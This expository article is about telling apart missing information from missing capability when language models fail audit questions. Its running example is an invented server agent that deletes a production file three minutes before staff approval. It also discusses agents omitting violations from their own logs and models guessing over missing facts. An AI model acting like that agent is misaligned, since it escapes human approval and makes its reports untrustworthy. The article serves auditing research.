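# Missing information or limited capability: finding out why a language model fails an audit question

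## What it means for a language model to fail an audit question

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it is given. People audit language models to find out how they behave, and also use them to do auditing work, such as reading the records other AI systems produce. In both cases, people ask the model questions with checkable answers, and it sometimes gets one wrong. It may have lacked the facts it needed, or it may have had them and failed to work out what followed from them.

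Suppose a company lets an AI agent look after its servers. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions on a computer without a person typing each command. The company has a firm rule that the agent may delete a production file, meaning a file that a live service depends on, only after a member of staff has approved the deletion. Staff enter their approvals in a register, which is separate from the agent's own log. The log shows that at 14:02 the agent asked for approval to delete a price list, and at 14:07 it deleted the file with the command `unlink`. The register shows that the approval came at 14:10, three minutes after the deletion, so the agent broke the rule.

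A second model is asked whether the agent deleted a production file without approval. The correct answer is yes, but the model answers no. The company may have given it only the log, which shows a request followed by a deletion, and the model may have inferred that someone gave approval in between. Or the model may have had both the log and the register, found the approval, and wrongly placed it before the deletion. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which classifies the reasoning errors of language models, calls a mistake about the timeline of events a "state tracking error". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model made that mistake or lacked the register.

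### Audits, audit questions and the model's two roles

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses the evidence to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. The company's check fits this well enough, since the claim is that the agent keeps to the approval rule and the evidence is the log and the register. The paper reserves "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it.

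Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's examination of its own system an evaluation, because the team is not independent. Others use "audit" less strictly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of integrated AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. The distinction matters little for interpreting a wrong answer, since the same explanations are possible whoever asked the question.

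How much an auditor can see matters a great deal. Auditors of AI systems typically work from outside the firm and without its cooperation, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), whereas a company under financial audit has to hand over its books. AI auditors therefore usually work with gaps in the record.

An audit question is a question with a checkable answer, put to a model either to examine that model or to have it examine something else. An answer is checkable if someone can establish it without relying on the model. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing AI agents, pairs every audit question with a label, which is the answer used to score each method.

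The audited model is the model being examined, and an auditor model is a model that examines. A chatbot is an audited model when researchers quiz it on state law to see whether the public can rely on it. The model that reads the log in the deleted-file case is an auditor model. It would also be an audited model if the company first tested it on a hundred old incidents with known outcomes.

### Where the information can sit

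The facts that an answer needs can be in three places. The first and most visible is the prompt, which contains the question and any record the auditor supplies, such as the log. The second is any source that the model can reach with tools, such as a search engine or a database. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these two by timing, since a document in the prompt is part of the input from the start, whereas a tool returns its result only when the model calls it. The company could leave the register out of the prompt and still give the model a tool to query it.

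The remaining place is the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text the model produces. A large model has billions of them. A training program sets them by running the model over many passages of text, the training data, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each step so that the model predicts the text better. Although this procedure doesn't store facts one by one, the finished model can reproduce many facts from the passages. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge, after "parameters", another word for weights. She also notes that models often ignore a supplied document when it conflicts with what they learned in training, so a fact in the prompt can have no effect on the answer.

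Some information is predictably missing from a model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists events after the end of the training data, and material such as a company's internal documents. The approvals register is an internal document, so no model could answer the deleted-file question from memory alone. But the log contains the word `unlink`, and only a model that has learned what this command does can tell that a deletion took place.

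The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data end. Developers state cutoffs for models in current use that range from June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's latest, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. The same review found that some developers give separate dates for the main body of training data and the later training (September 2025 and May 2026 for Nemotron 3 Ultra), and it found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek or Qwen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model lacks newer facts, because data the developer collected later can introduce them.

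Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff does not settle what it knows. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 according to the developer and April 2024 according to the model itself. The benchmark's own tests, which look for sudden changes in how well a model answers questions about dated events, put the last such change in December 2024. A model's knowledge also tends to decline gradually before its cutoff. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models month by month on financial facts, without any documents, and described the results with a curve that starts high, declines and then stays low. For facts from the months of decline, an auditor cannot assume either that the model knows them or that it does not. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's weights how far its knowledge extends, although anyone can check the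 dates on the documents in a prompt.

### Four combinations and one score

A model may or may not have the information an audit question requires, and it may or may not have the capability to use it. Capability here means what a model can reliably do under stated conditions, given the needed information and a real attempt. A clumsy prompt can hide a capability, so testers work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. The combinations in the deleted-file case are as follows.

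| Information | Ability to order the events | What the model does | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present: log and register | Present | Compares 14:07 with 14:10 | Yes (right) |
| Present: log and register | Absent | Places the approval before the deletion | No (wrong) |
| Absent: log only | Present | Has no approval time to compare, and supposes that staff agreed | No (wrong) |
| Absent: log only | Absent | Supposes that staff agreed, and would have misordered the times anyway | No (wrong) |

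Three of the four rows end in the same wrong answer. In the last row, the model lacks the register and also handles the timeline poorly. A company that supplies the missing register and asks again will get another "no", and may wrongly conclude that the register was never the problem.

Guessing makes the results even harder to interpret, since a guess on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time in any row. A model with only the log might see no approval there and conclude that nobody gave one. It would answer "yes", which matches the answer key, although the log alone does not settle the question. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the label "lucky guess" for cases where a model reaches the correct answer by invalid or irrelevant reasoning.

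Models often answer correctly without the source. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put questions about same-day BBC reports to six chatbots, all with knowledge cutoffs before the events. The chatbots in one comparison got 89 to 97% right with web search and 51 to 61% without it. The questions had five options, so blind guessing would give 20%. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the supplied text did not contain enough to answer. These results are not all luck, since a model can fill a gap from its weights or rule out implausible options. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had the record and understood it.

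A little arithmetic shows how much a single score leaves open. Let *p* be the share of questions for which the model had the information, *a* its accuracy on those questions, and *g* its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

*A* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *g*.

An auditor who knows only *A* has one equation and three unknowns. If guessing gives *g* = 0.5, a model that reads flawlessly but receives the register in only 40% of cases scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A model that always receives the register but gets the order of events wrong in 30% of cases also scores 0.70. If the company now supplies every register, the first model's score rises to 100%, while the second's stays at 70%. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about audits of AI agents, where "a thin record and a weak method produce the same number".

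Metaxa's research group audited chatbots by collecting thousands of their answers to questions about abortion law in the United States and comparing them with a data set of each state's law. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. Penn Engineering's published account doesn't explain the gap, and several explanations would fit. The stricter states may have changed their laws too recently for the changes to appear in the models' training data. Or the models may have learned the statutes but make errors on the exceptions and week limits. A model that mostly answers "legal", whatever the state, could even do well in Vermont and badly in North Dakota without having learned the law of either.

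These explanations call for different repairs. A chatbot with outdated law needs a current source, while one that misapplies the exceptions needs a better model or a better method, such as working through the conditions one at a time. The wrong repair helps very little, because a stronger model still cannot read a register it has no access to.

Neither cause can safely be assumed to be the usual one. In the news study, failures to find the right source made up 71.5% of the 1,497 errors, and misreading a correct source made up only 3.3%. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, attributes 37.7% of completely wrong runs to reasoning errors and 36.3% to failures of retrieval or tools. The news study's figures also need careful interpretation, because Suzgun and colleagues concede that their categories do not cleanly separate the model from the search system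 around it, since the model helps choose the search terms and sources.

### Cases that fit neither label

Sometimes the question or its answer key is at fault. The person who wrote the deleted-file question counted an approval at 14:10 as too late. If the company's rule allows approval after the event, the answer key is wrong and the model's "no" is right. Joren and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which two people share a name and the answer key concerns one of them while the supplied text describes the other. A model that reads the text correctly is then marked wrong.

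In other cases the weights hold a fact that the model fails to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but cannot name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Accuracy alone does not distinguish this recall failure from missing knowledge. A developer would need more training data or a larger model to fix missing knowledge, but would fix a recall failure by working on how the model uses what it has stored.

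In the last kind of case, the model could have obtained the evidence but did not. For example, an auditor model with a tool for querying the register may never use it. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied agents that searched a collection of documents, received short snippets, and answered without opening any of the documents. When they made the software refuse any answer until the agent had read something, accuracy on the questions where the agents would otherwise have skipped reading rose by 14.9 to 19.9 percentage points, with the same model and search system. An agent in *SciExplore* (2026) looked for mutations in a particular gene, saw no direct match on the first page of search results, and concluded that no evidence existed. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing software documentation, found that some agents stopped before reaching the decisive file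 and assumed a reasonable-sounding convention instead, much as the auditor model assumed that staff must have agreed to the deletion.

In such a case, the register was missing from the prompt, but the model could have looked it up. Whether the information was "present" depends on whether the auditor counts only the prompt or also the sources the model could reach. An auditor who reports that a model lacked the facts therefore has to state which sources the model could reach and whether it opened them.

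## Questions that the supplied material cannot answer

Once an auditor knows which sources a model could reach, the next step is to check whether those sources contain enough information to answer the question. If they do not, even a perfect reader could only guess, so a wrong answer is poor evidence about how well the model reads.

### A definition of answerability

An audit question is answerable if its answer is the same in every state of the world compatible with the supplied material and the background knowledge the auditor allows. In symbols, let *M* be the material, *B* the background knowledge, *W*(*M*, *B*) the set of all states compatible with both, and *q*(*w*) the correct answer in state *w*. The question is answerable if *q*(*w*) is the same for every *w* in *W*(*M*, *B*). If *q*(*w*) varies, the correct verdict is "undecidable".

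In the deleted-file case, the agent's log is consistent with staff approving the deletion at 14:05, approving it at 14:10, or never approving it. The agent followed the rule only if they approved it at 14:05, so the log alone isn't enough to determine whether it broke the rule. Adding the register establishes that approval came at 14:10, which means the agent broke the rule.

Under this definition, whether a question is answerable does not depend on the model. A question can be answerable even if it is too hard for every existing model, and a better model cannot make an unanswerable question answerable.

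Additional records normally only rule out possible states of the world, so a question that can be answered stays answerable as more arrive. The exception is when records contradict each other. If the log dates the deletion to 14:07 and a backup copy of the log dates it to 14:12, both cannot be right. The auditor then has to allow that one of them is wrong, so the deletion may have come after the 14:10 approval, and the question becomes undecidable again.

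### How this differs from "sufficient context"

Joren and colleagues define a similar idea for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, which they call the context. The context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. They also say, more loosely, that sufficient context contains everything needed for a "definitive answer", and they count incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory context as insufficient.

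Neither definition requires anyone to know the right answer beforehand. Under both, a record can be clear but false, and a careful reader will then draw a false conclusion.

The definitions differ in how much doubt they allow. Taken alone, the formal sentence in *Sufficient Context* would count the log-only version of the deleted-file question as having sufficient context, because "no" is a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that a context supporting several plausible answers let the reader tell which one applies. In their example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they call it sufficient, because Ali almost certainly lives in France.

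But Ali could live in Texas and have been on holiday in France. That possibility fits the material, so the question is still undecidable under the stricter definition. The looser standard makes sense for a search engine, whose users want the likely answer. An auditor who is about to report that someone broke a rule should decide beforehand how unlikely a possibility must be to be ignored.

### Hard cases

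An ambiguous question can have a definite answer on each reading. Joren and colleagues imagine someone asking what sport Mia plays, given a context in which Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. They call this context sufficient because it answers the question whichever Mia is meant. Under the stricter definition, these are two answerable questions, and a good reply answers both. If the answer key lists only basketball, some good replies will be marked wrong. "Without approval" in the deleted-file question is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean "without prior approval" or "without any approval at all".

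When a question depends on background knowledge, such as the meaning of the `unlink` command in the log, the auditor can't tell whether it is answerable until someone specifies how much of that knowledge the model may use. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that combines the context with what the model already knows, but they also count context as insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context leaves out. Under the stricter definition, the auditor must choose what background knowledge to include in the term *B*. If *B* includes the common computer commands, the question about the deletion is answerable, and a model that has never learned `unlink` fails it for lack of knowledge.

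Sometimes the available information is enough to reach a conclusion even though a value is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such cases, using 16 scoring systems that doctors use to make decisions. One, the CHADS2 score, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk, so a patient with an earlier stroke is at high risk even if the notes omit the other four factors.

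Watanabe and colleagues turn this into a simple calculation. Let *S*min and *S*max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and *T* the threshold. The case is decidable if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*, and undecidable otherwise. Suppose that a patient has heart failure, no other risk factor on record, and no recorded age. The total is 1 or 2, and only 2 meets the threshold, so nobody can say whether the patient is at high risk. Without the heart failure, the total would be 0 or 1 and the missing age would not matter. This is the stricter definition applied to a small set of possible worlds. For the same reason, an auditor should not withhold judgement over every gap. If the company's rule required two approvals before a deletion, and the register showed that one of them came three minutes too late, the rule would have been broken whatever the time of the other.

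A missing log entry is the hardest of these cases because the reader has to decide what its absence means. If the register contains no approval for a deletion, perhaps nobody gave one, or perhaps somebody did and the entry was lost. The reader can conclude that nobody approved the deletion only if the register is complete for the relevant period.

### Auditable claims and the undecidable verdict

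Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposed in October a way to settle such matters before anyone opens a log. (Zhao also led the work on CatchBench.) A claim about an agent is auditable when four things are specified:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
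- the rule for reaching a verdict

"Our agent is safe" cannot be audited because it states no policy to check the agent's actions against. A claim that every action met a stated policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

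In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand, and the permission must appear on a server that the agent does not control. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of permissions, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that handles all external email.

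For one email, all three records agree and the approval came four seconds before delivery, so that email complied. For a second, the agent logged only a click in its own chat window. The permission server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching permission, so the email broke the policy, which contradicts the whole March claim. A third email also has no permission in the surviving records, but the firm lost that hour of the server's log in a storage migration. We can't decide whether this email complied, because the lost part may have contained the permission. A fourth email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, although the agent's log is signed and passes verification. This case is also undecidable, because a person may have sent the email from the same account.

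The email that broke the policy and the one with the lost hour differ in whether the server's log is complete. The March claim resembles the stroke score in that one proven violation settles it, whatever happened in the undecidable cases.

A short proof supports the undecidable verdict. Suppose a claim is true in one possible world and false in another, but both would leave the auditor with identical records. Any fixed rule that reads those records must return the same verdict in both worlds. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues use this result to show that one violation can contradict a claim, but an agent's own log can never support a claim, because the agent could have left a violation out. Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects only the entries the log contains.

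Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof that independent systems record accurately and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. These assumptions may not hold in real cases, and they did not test the method on real records. The method still improves on a yes-or-no format, because an auditor model with only the agent's log could reply "undecidable: the approvals register is missing". That reply would be correct, and the company would know what to fetch.

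### Checking answerability with a grader model

Checking by hand whether thousands of questions are answerable is slow, so researchers use a grader model, which is a language model that labels questions or scores answers. Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it instructions based on their definition, one worked example, and a question with its context, and it returned a label of "sufficient" or "insufficient". They did not give it the correct answer or any model's response.

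They tested the grader on 115 question-and-context pairs that they had labelled by hand. They made the set difficult, for instance by including contexts that mention the right people or places without answering the question. The grader agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs, and on 87.0% without the worked example. A much cruder method, which checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the context, reached 80.9%. With only 115 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 93% figure is wide, from about 87% to 96%.

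It also does not carry over to every kind of question. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran the same procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader. Its accuracy ranged from 59 to 88% across 11 question sets and was lowest on questions that require inference or several steps of reasoning.

### Identify, then verify

Jain and Garimella suspected that asking for a plain yes-or-no judgement was part of the problem, so they asked the model to identify what was missing instead.

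1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question and the context and describes any information that is missing. It does this five times, with a setting that makes its replies vary.
2. A program converts the five replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the reply most similar to the others. If the replies have too little in common, the method can default to "insufficient".
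3. GPT-4o receives the chosen reply and searches the context for the information that is supposedly missing.
4. If GPT-4o finds it, the verdict is "sufficient". If not, the verdict is "insufficient", and the reply names the gap.

The method uses repeated runs because single replies are unstable. The share of questions with conflicting judgements rose sharply between one run and two, and levelled off after four. The final search guards against falsely reported gaps, and on some question sets it corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the earlier steps.

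The table gives the share of correct verdicts on five of the sets. The last column shows GPT-4o's results when it was instructed to accept only explicit statements, not inferences.

| Questions | Grader model | Identify, then verify | With a strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining two Wikipedia passages) | 84.0% | 85.2% | – |
| MuSiQue-Full (two to four steps of reasoning) | 59.5% | 72.1% | – |
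| BBC set (questions on news reports) | 63.9% | 78.8% | – |
| SQuAD v2 (single passages) | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval (passages with the answer removed) | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method helps most when a question needs several steps or an inference. On SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, it did much worse than the simple grader until Jain and Garimella made the verifier stricter. They did this after studying its errors on those two benchmarks, so the improved results may overstate how well it works. An auditor with new material would have to decide how strict to make the verifier without seeing the results.

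Some of the disagreement comes from the labels, and a score for detecting answerability depends on how they define it. One FaithEval question asks what teachers are at high risk for. FaithEval deleted the sentence about burnout and labelled the passage insufficient, but the passage still lists occupational stress as a hazard, which is a reasonable answer. In another example, a news report puts Metallica's 2004 earnings at $43.1 million "thanks to" a tour, and the question asks how much the band earned from the tour. The passage is labelled sufficient, although the total could include other income.

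### Right answers without enough information, and wrong answers with it

Joren and colleagues used the grader's labels to look separately at questions whose context was insufficient. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered at least 35% of these correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, for instance on a question about which of two bands has more members. In other cases the context contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from memory. For example, one question was about an actress's role in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context named the actresses but not their roles, so a model had to know those already. Models also guessed the intended reading of ambiguous questions, and the grader's label was occasionally wrong.

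Joren and colleagues think that memory explains most of these correct answers. In support of this, Jain and Garimella found, when filtering questions before their own tests, that GPT-4o could answer more than half of the HotpotQA questions without any context. But memory doesn't explain all of the correct answers, because Joren and colleagues still found many after removing the questions that a model could answer without context.

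Even with sufficient context, the models sometimes failed, usually by giving a wrong answer instead of declining to answer or asking for missing information. In some cases, the model's reply matched the source document but the answer key did not. In others, the model had all the information it needed but failed to combine it, especially when the question required several steps or some arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause in a substantial number of cases. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but a "sufficient" label will still not be enough to identify the cause of a wrong answer.

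### When a faulty question counts as a model failure

Coding benchmarks are a well-documented case in which people blamed models for failures caused by faulty questions. In SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, the supplied material is a description of a real software problem and the code from before the repair. The model writes a change, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the original repair.

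OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to remove faulty problems from this benchmark. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. It kept 500 and released them that August as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

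In 18.8% of the 138 problems, the description omitted something that the tests required. One problem came from a repair that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the others. Nobody could have known from the description that the other two repairs were wanted, so these failures are due to missing information.

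A further 35.5% had tests that were too strict. One of these tasks was to add the ability to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could solve the problem but give the function another name, and still fail. The description is clear enough about what the software should do, so the fault is in the tests. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

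These percentages describe problems that a strong model kept failing, so they overstate how common faults are across the benchmark. The faulty problems amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, which is not far above the best score at the time. But models did pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on release notes it had learned in training, which mentioned the parameter missing from the problem description.

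After recommending that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) put the share of broken tasks at about 30%, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were judged broken. A separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

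This audit sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit a requirement, descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that check too little. The last type has the opposite effect from the others, because it lets incomplete work pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. Even if the best of them solved every sound task, at least 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from tasks that the reviewers judged broken. The February audit could hardly have found tests that check too little, since it started from tasks that a model had failed.

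It is sometimes hard to tell an omitted requirement from an overly strict test. Someone could repair the `get_annotation` problem by adding the name to the description or by rewriting the test, and the agents and engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro sometimes disagreed about which fault a task had. An auditor can check whether a competent person who did everything the description asks would have done what was needed. If so, the test is at fault; otherwise, the model lacked information.

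### Whether models notice the gap

A model that lacks a necessary fact can still respond well by saying so. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using 1,311 mathematics problems from which they had deleted either the question or a fact needed to answer it. For example, a problem might ask for a bicycle's speed in inches per second without giving its speed in any other unit. They tested five reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-plus, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Grok-3-mini.

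The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time when given only the problem, and about 50% of the time when the instructions told them to ask if they needed to. They asked questions about complete problems at most 8% of the time. When a fact was missing and they did not ask for it, their reasoning was usually longer than on complete problems, in one case more than two and a half times as long.

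The extra instruction didn't mention the bicycle or any other problem, so the rise from 25 to 50% means that some of the failures to ask were habit. An auditor who never tells a model that it may ask will underestimate how often it can spot a gap. The figures count only requests for information, so a model that stated an assumption and answered on that basis got no credit. DeepSeek R1 also helped to write the incomplete problems and judged whether the uninstructed models had asked a question. All five models have since been superseded, and newer ones could behave differently. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*.

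Habit does not explain the ClinDet-Bench results as easily, because "Unable to determine" was always an available answer. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and used only scoring systems that a model had first explained correctly. With complete notes, the models were right 93 to 100% of the time. When something was missing but the conclusion still held, models given a plain prompt were right 80 to 100% of the time. When the missing item could change the conclusion, accuracy fell to 11 to 64%.

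When asked to reason step by step, the models gave 125 wrong answers. In 81.6% of these, the model filled in a plausible value for the missing item and treated it as known. The auditor model that assumed staff must have approved the deletion made the same mistake. In another 14.4% of the wrong answers, the model treated the missing information as decisive and either declined to judge or chose the more serious verdict as a precaution.

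Instructing models to choose "Unable to determine" when in doubt improved their results on undecidable cases but worsened them on decidable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 64% to 86% on the undecidable cases and fell from 81% to 62% on the decidable ones. Across models and prompts, those that did better on one kind of case tended to do worse on the other. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed how often models abstained overall but did not make them much better at recognizing when to abstain. A test with only undecidable questions would not reveal this, since a model could get full marks by abstaining every time.

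Giving a model some material can make it less likely to abstain, even if the material is inadequate. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. An auditor model that receives an incomplete log may also be less likely to abstain, and such models tend not to notice when someone has removed entries from a record.

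The largest of these tests concerns questions from the public on matters such as benefits and immigration. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, built a collection of over 22,000 questions and answers from the British government's website. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models received 7,355 of these questions each and four OpenAI models received 500, so none answered the full set. The models answered from memory, without access to the website.

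Without example answers in the prompt, the models abstained on between 0 and 1.37% of questions. The program that counted abstentions mistook about 0.67% of ordinary answers for abstentions, so most of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero. Many answers were good, but every model also gave some very poor ones. One of the errors listed in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* is Llama 3.1 8B's statement that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

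The models tested almost never declined to answer, although each was sometimes badly wrong. The institute sums this up by saying that AI is "not brave enough" to admit ignorance, but the results do not fully support that claim. Every question had an answer on the government's website, so abstaining was never the only correct response, and nobody measured which facts each model had stored. The study also counted answers that included a warning or advice to consult an expert as ordinary answers.

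### Why a confident wrong answer can have both causes

When a model guesses wrongly on an unanswerable question, missing information explains only part of the failure. The model lacked the information it needed to find out whether the agent had broken the rule. But it answered "no" when the correct answer was "undecidable", which required nothing beyond the log.

Whether the material settles a question depends only on the question, the material and the background knowledge that the auditor allows. A model given all three has the information it needs to recognise when the material is insufficient. This is true even if the model cannot tell whether a log is complete, because the possibility of a lost entry is then one reason the question cannot be settled. Recognising a gap is therefore a separate capability, and the ClinDet-Bench results show that a model can lack it while reading complete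 records almost perfectly.

One objection is that a model may detect the gap and guess anyway because its training rewarded definite answers. Huang and colleagues' study partly supports this, since one sentence of instruction doubled the rate of asking. But even when Watanabe and colleagues offered "Unable to determine" as an answer and told the models to use it when in doubt, the models got 14 to 57% of the undecidable cases wrong, so prompting removed only part of the problem for those models.

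Before attributing a wrong answer to the model, an auditor has to check that "undecidable" was an available answer. If the form accepts only yes or no, it forces the model to guess, and a wrong guess is the fault of the form. Once the option is available, the company could put the deleted-file question to the model twice, first with the log alone and then with the approvals register added (the full-information version of the test). The right answers are "undecidable, because the approvals register is missing" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" and then "yes" can put the events in order but did not identify the register as missing information. Supplying the register corrects this answer, but the model may still guess when the next log is incomplete.

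## When a failure shows that a capability is missing

Suppose the company gives the auditor model both the log and the approvals register, and the model still says that the agent did nothing wrong. Missing information cannot explain this answer, because the two records contain both times. But one wrong answer is weak evidence that the model cannot put events in order. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause could be an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a program that misread the model's answer.

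### Performance and competence

Psychologists face the same problem with people and animals. They distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do, from performance, how it behaves on a given occasion. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. For example, native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed" even though they know how to conjugate the verb.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who study machines should make the same distinction, and gives an example from research on infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that objects fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, and may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well.

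Sometimes the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing capability than his failure to speak.

Firestone gives the example of a study of nine image-recognition networks. They performed at or near chance at detecting whether two shapes were the same, but easily learned to detect whether two shapes were touching. The pictures and the form of the answer were alike in both tasks, so neither can explain the failure. Those networks are old now, but an auditor can still use the method. The company could ask its model whether staff ever approved the deletion, which requires the same documents and the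 same yes-or-no answer but no comparison of times. If the model gets this right and still fails the original question, the ordering of events is more likely to be the problem.

### The conditional account

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition based on the same idea. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More precisely, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions when its output is best explained as being directed at the task. The background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings for sampling the output.

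The "if" clause excludes successes that have nothing to do with the task. In one of their examples, someone tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the correct answer, 57, without adding the two numbers.

#### Which conditions are suitable

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as a condition that the evaluator may vary. They allow any conditions, as long as the model is attempting the task. When comparing two models, they would look for the best prompt for each, because a shared prompt may suit one better than the other.

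An auditor often has a narrower question about what a model can do as deployed. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by holding the conditions of the deployment fixed. They imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general capability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack it. Similarly, "our auditing tool misorders events" is a different claim from "this model cannot order events", and the company can establish the first by testing only its own tool.

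#### What trying means

Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for "trying", which here doesn't imply that the model has a will. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign.

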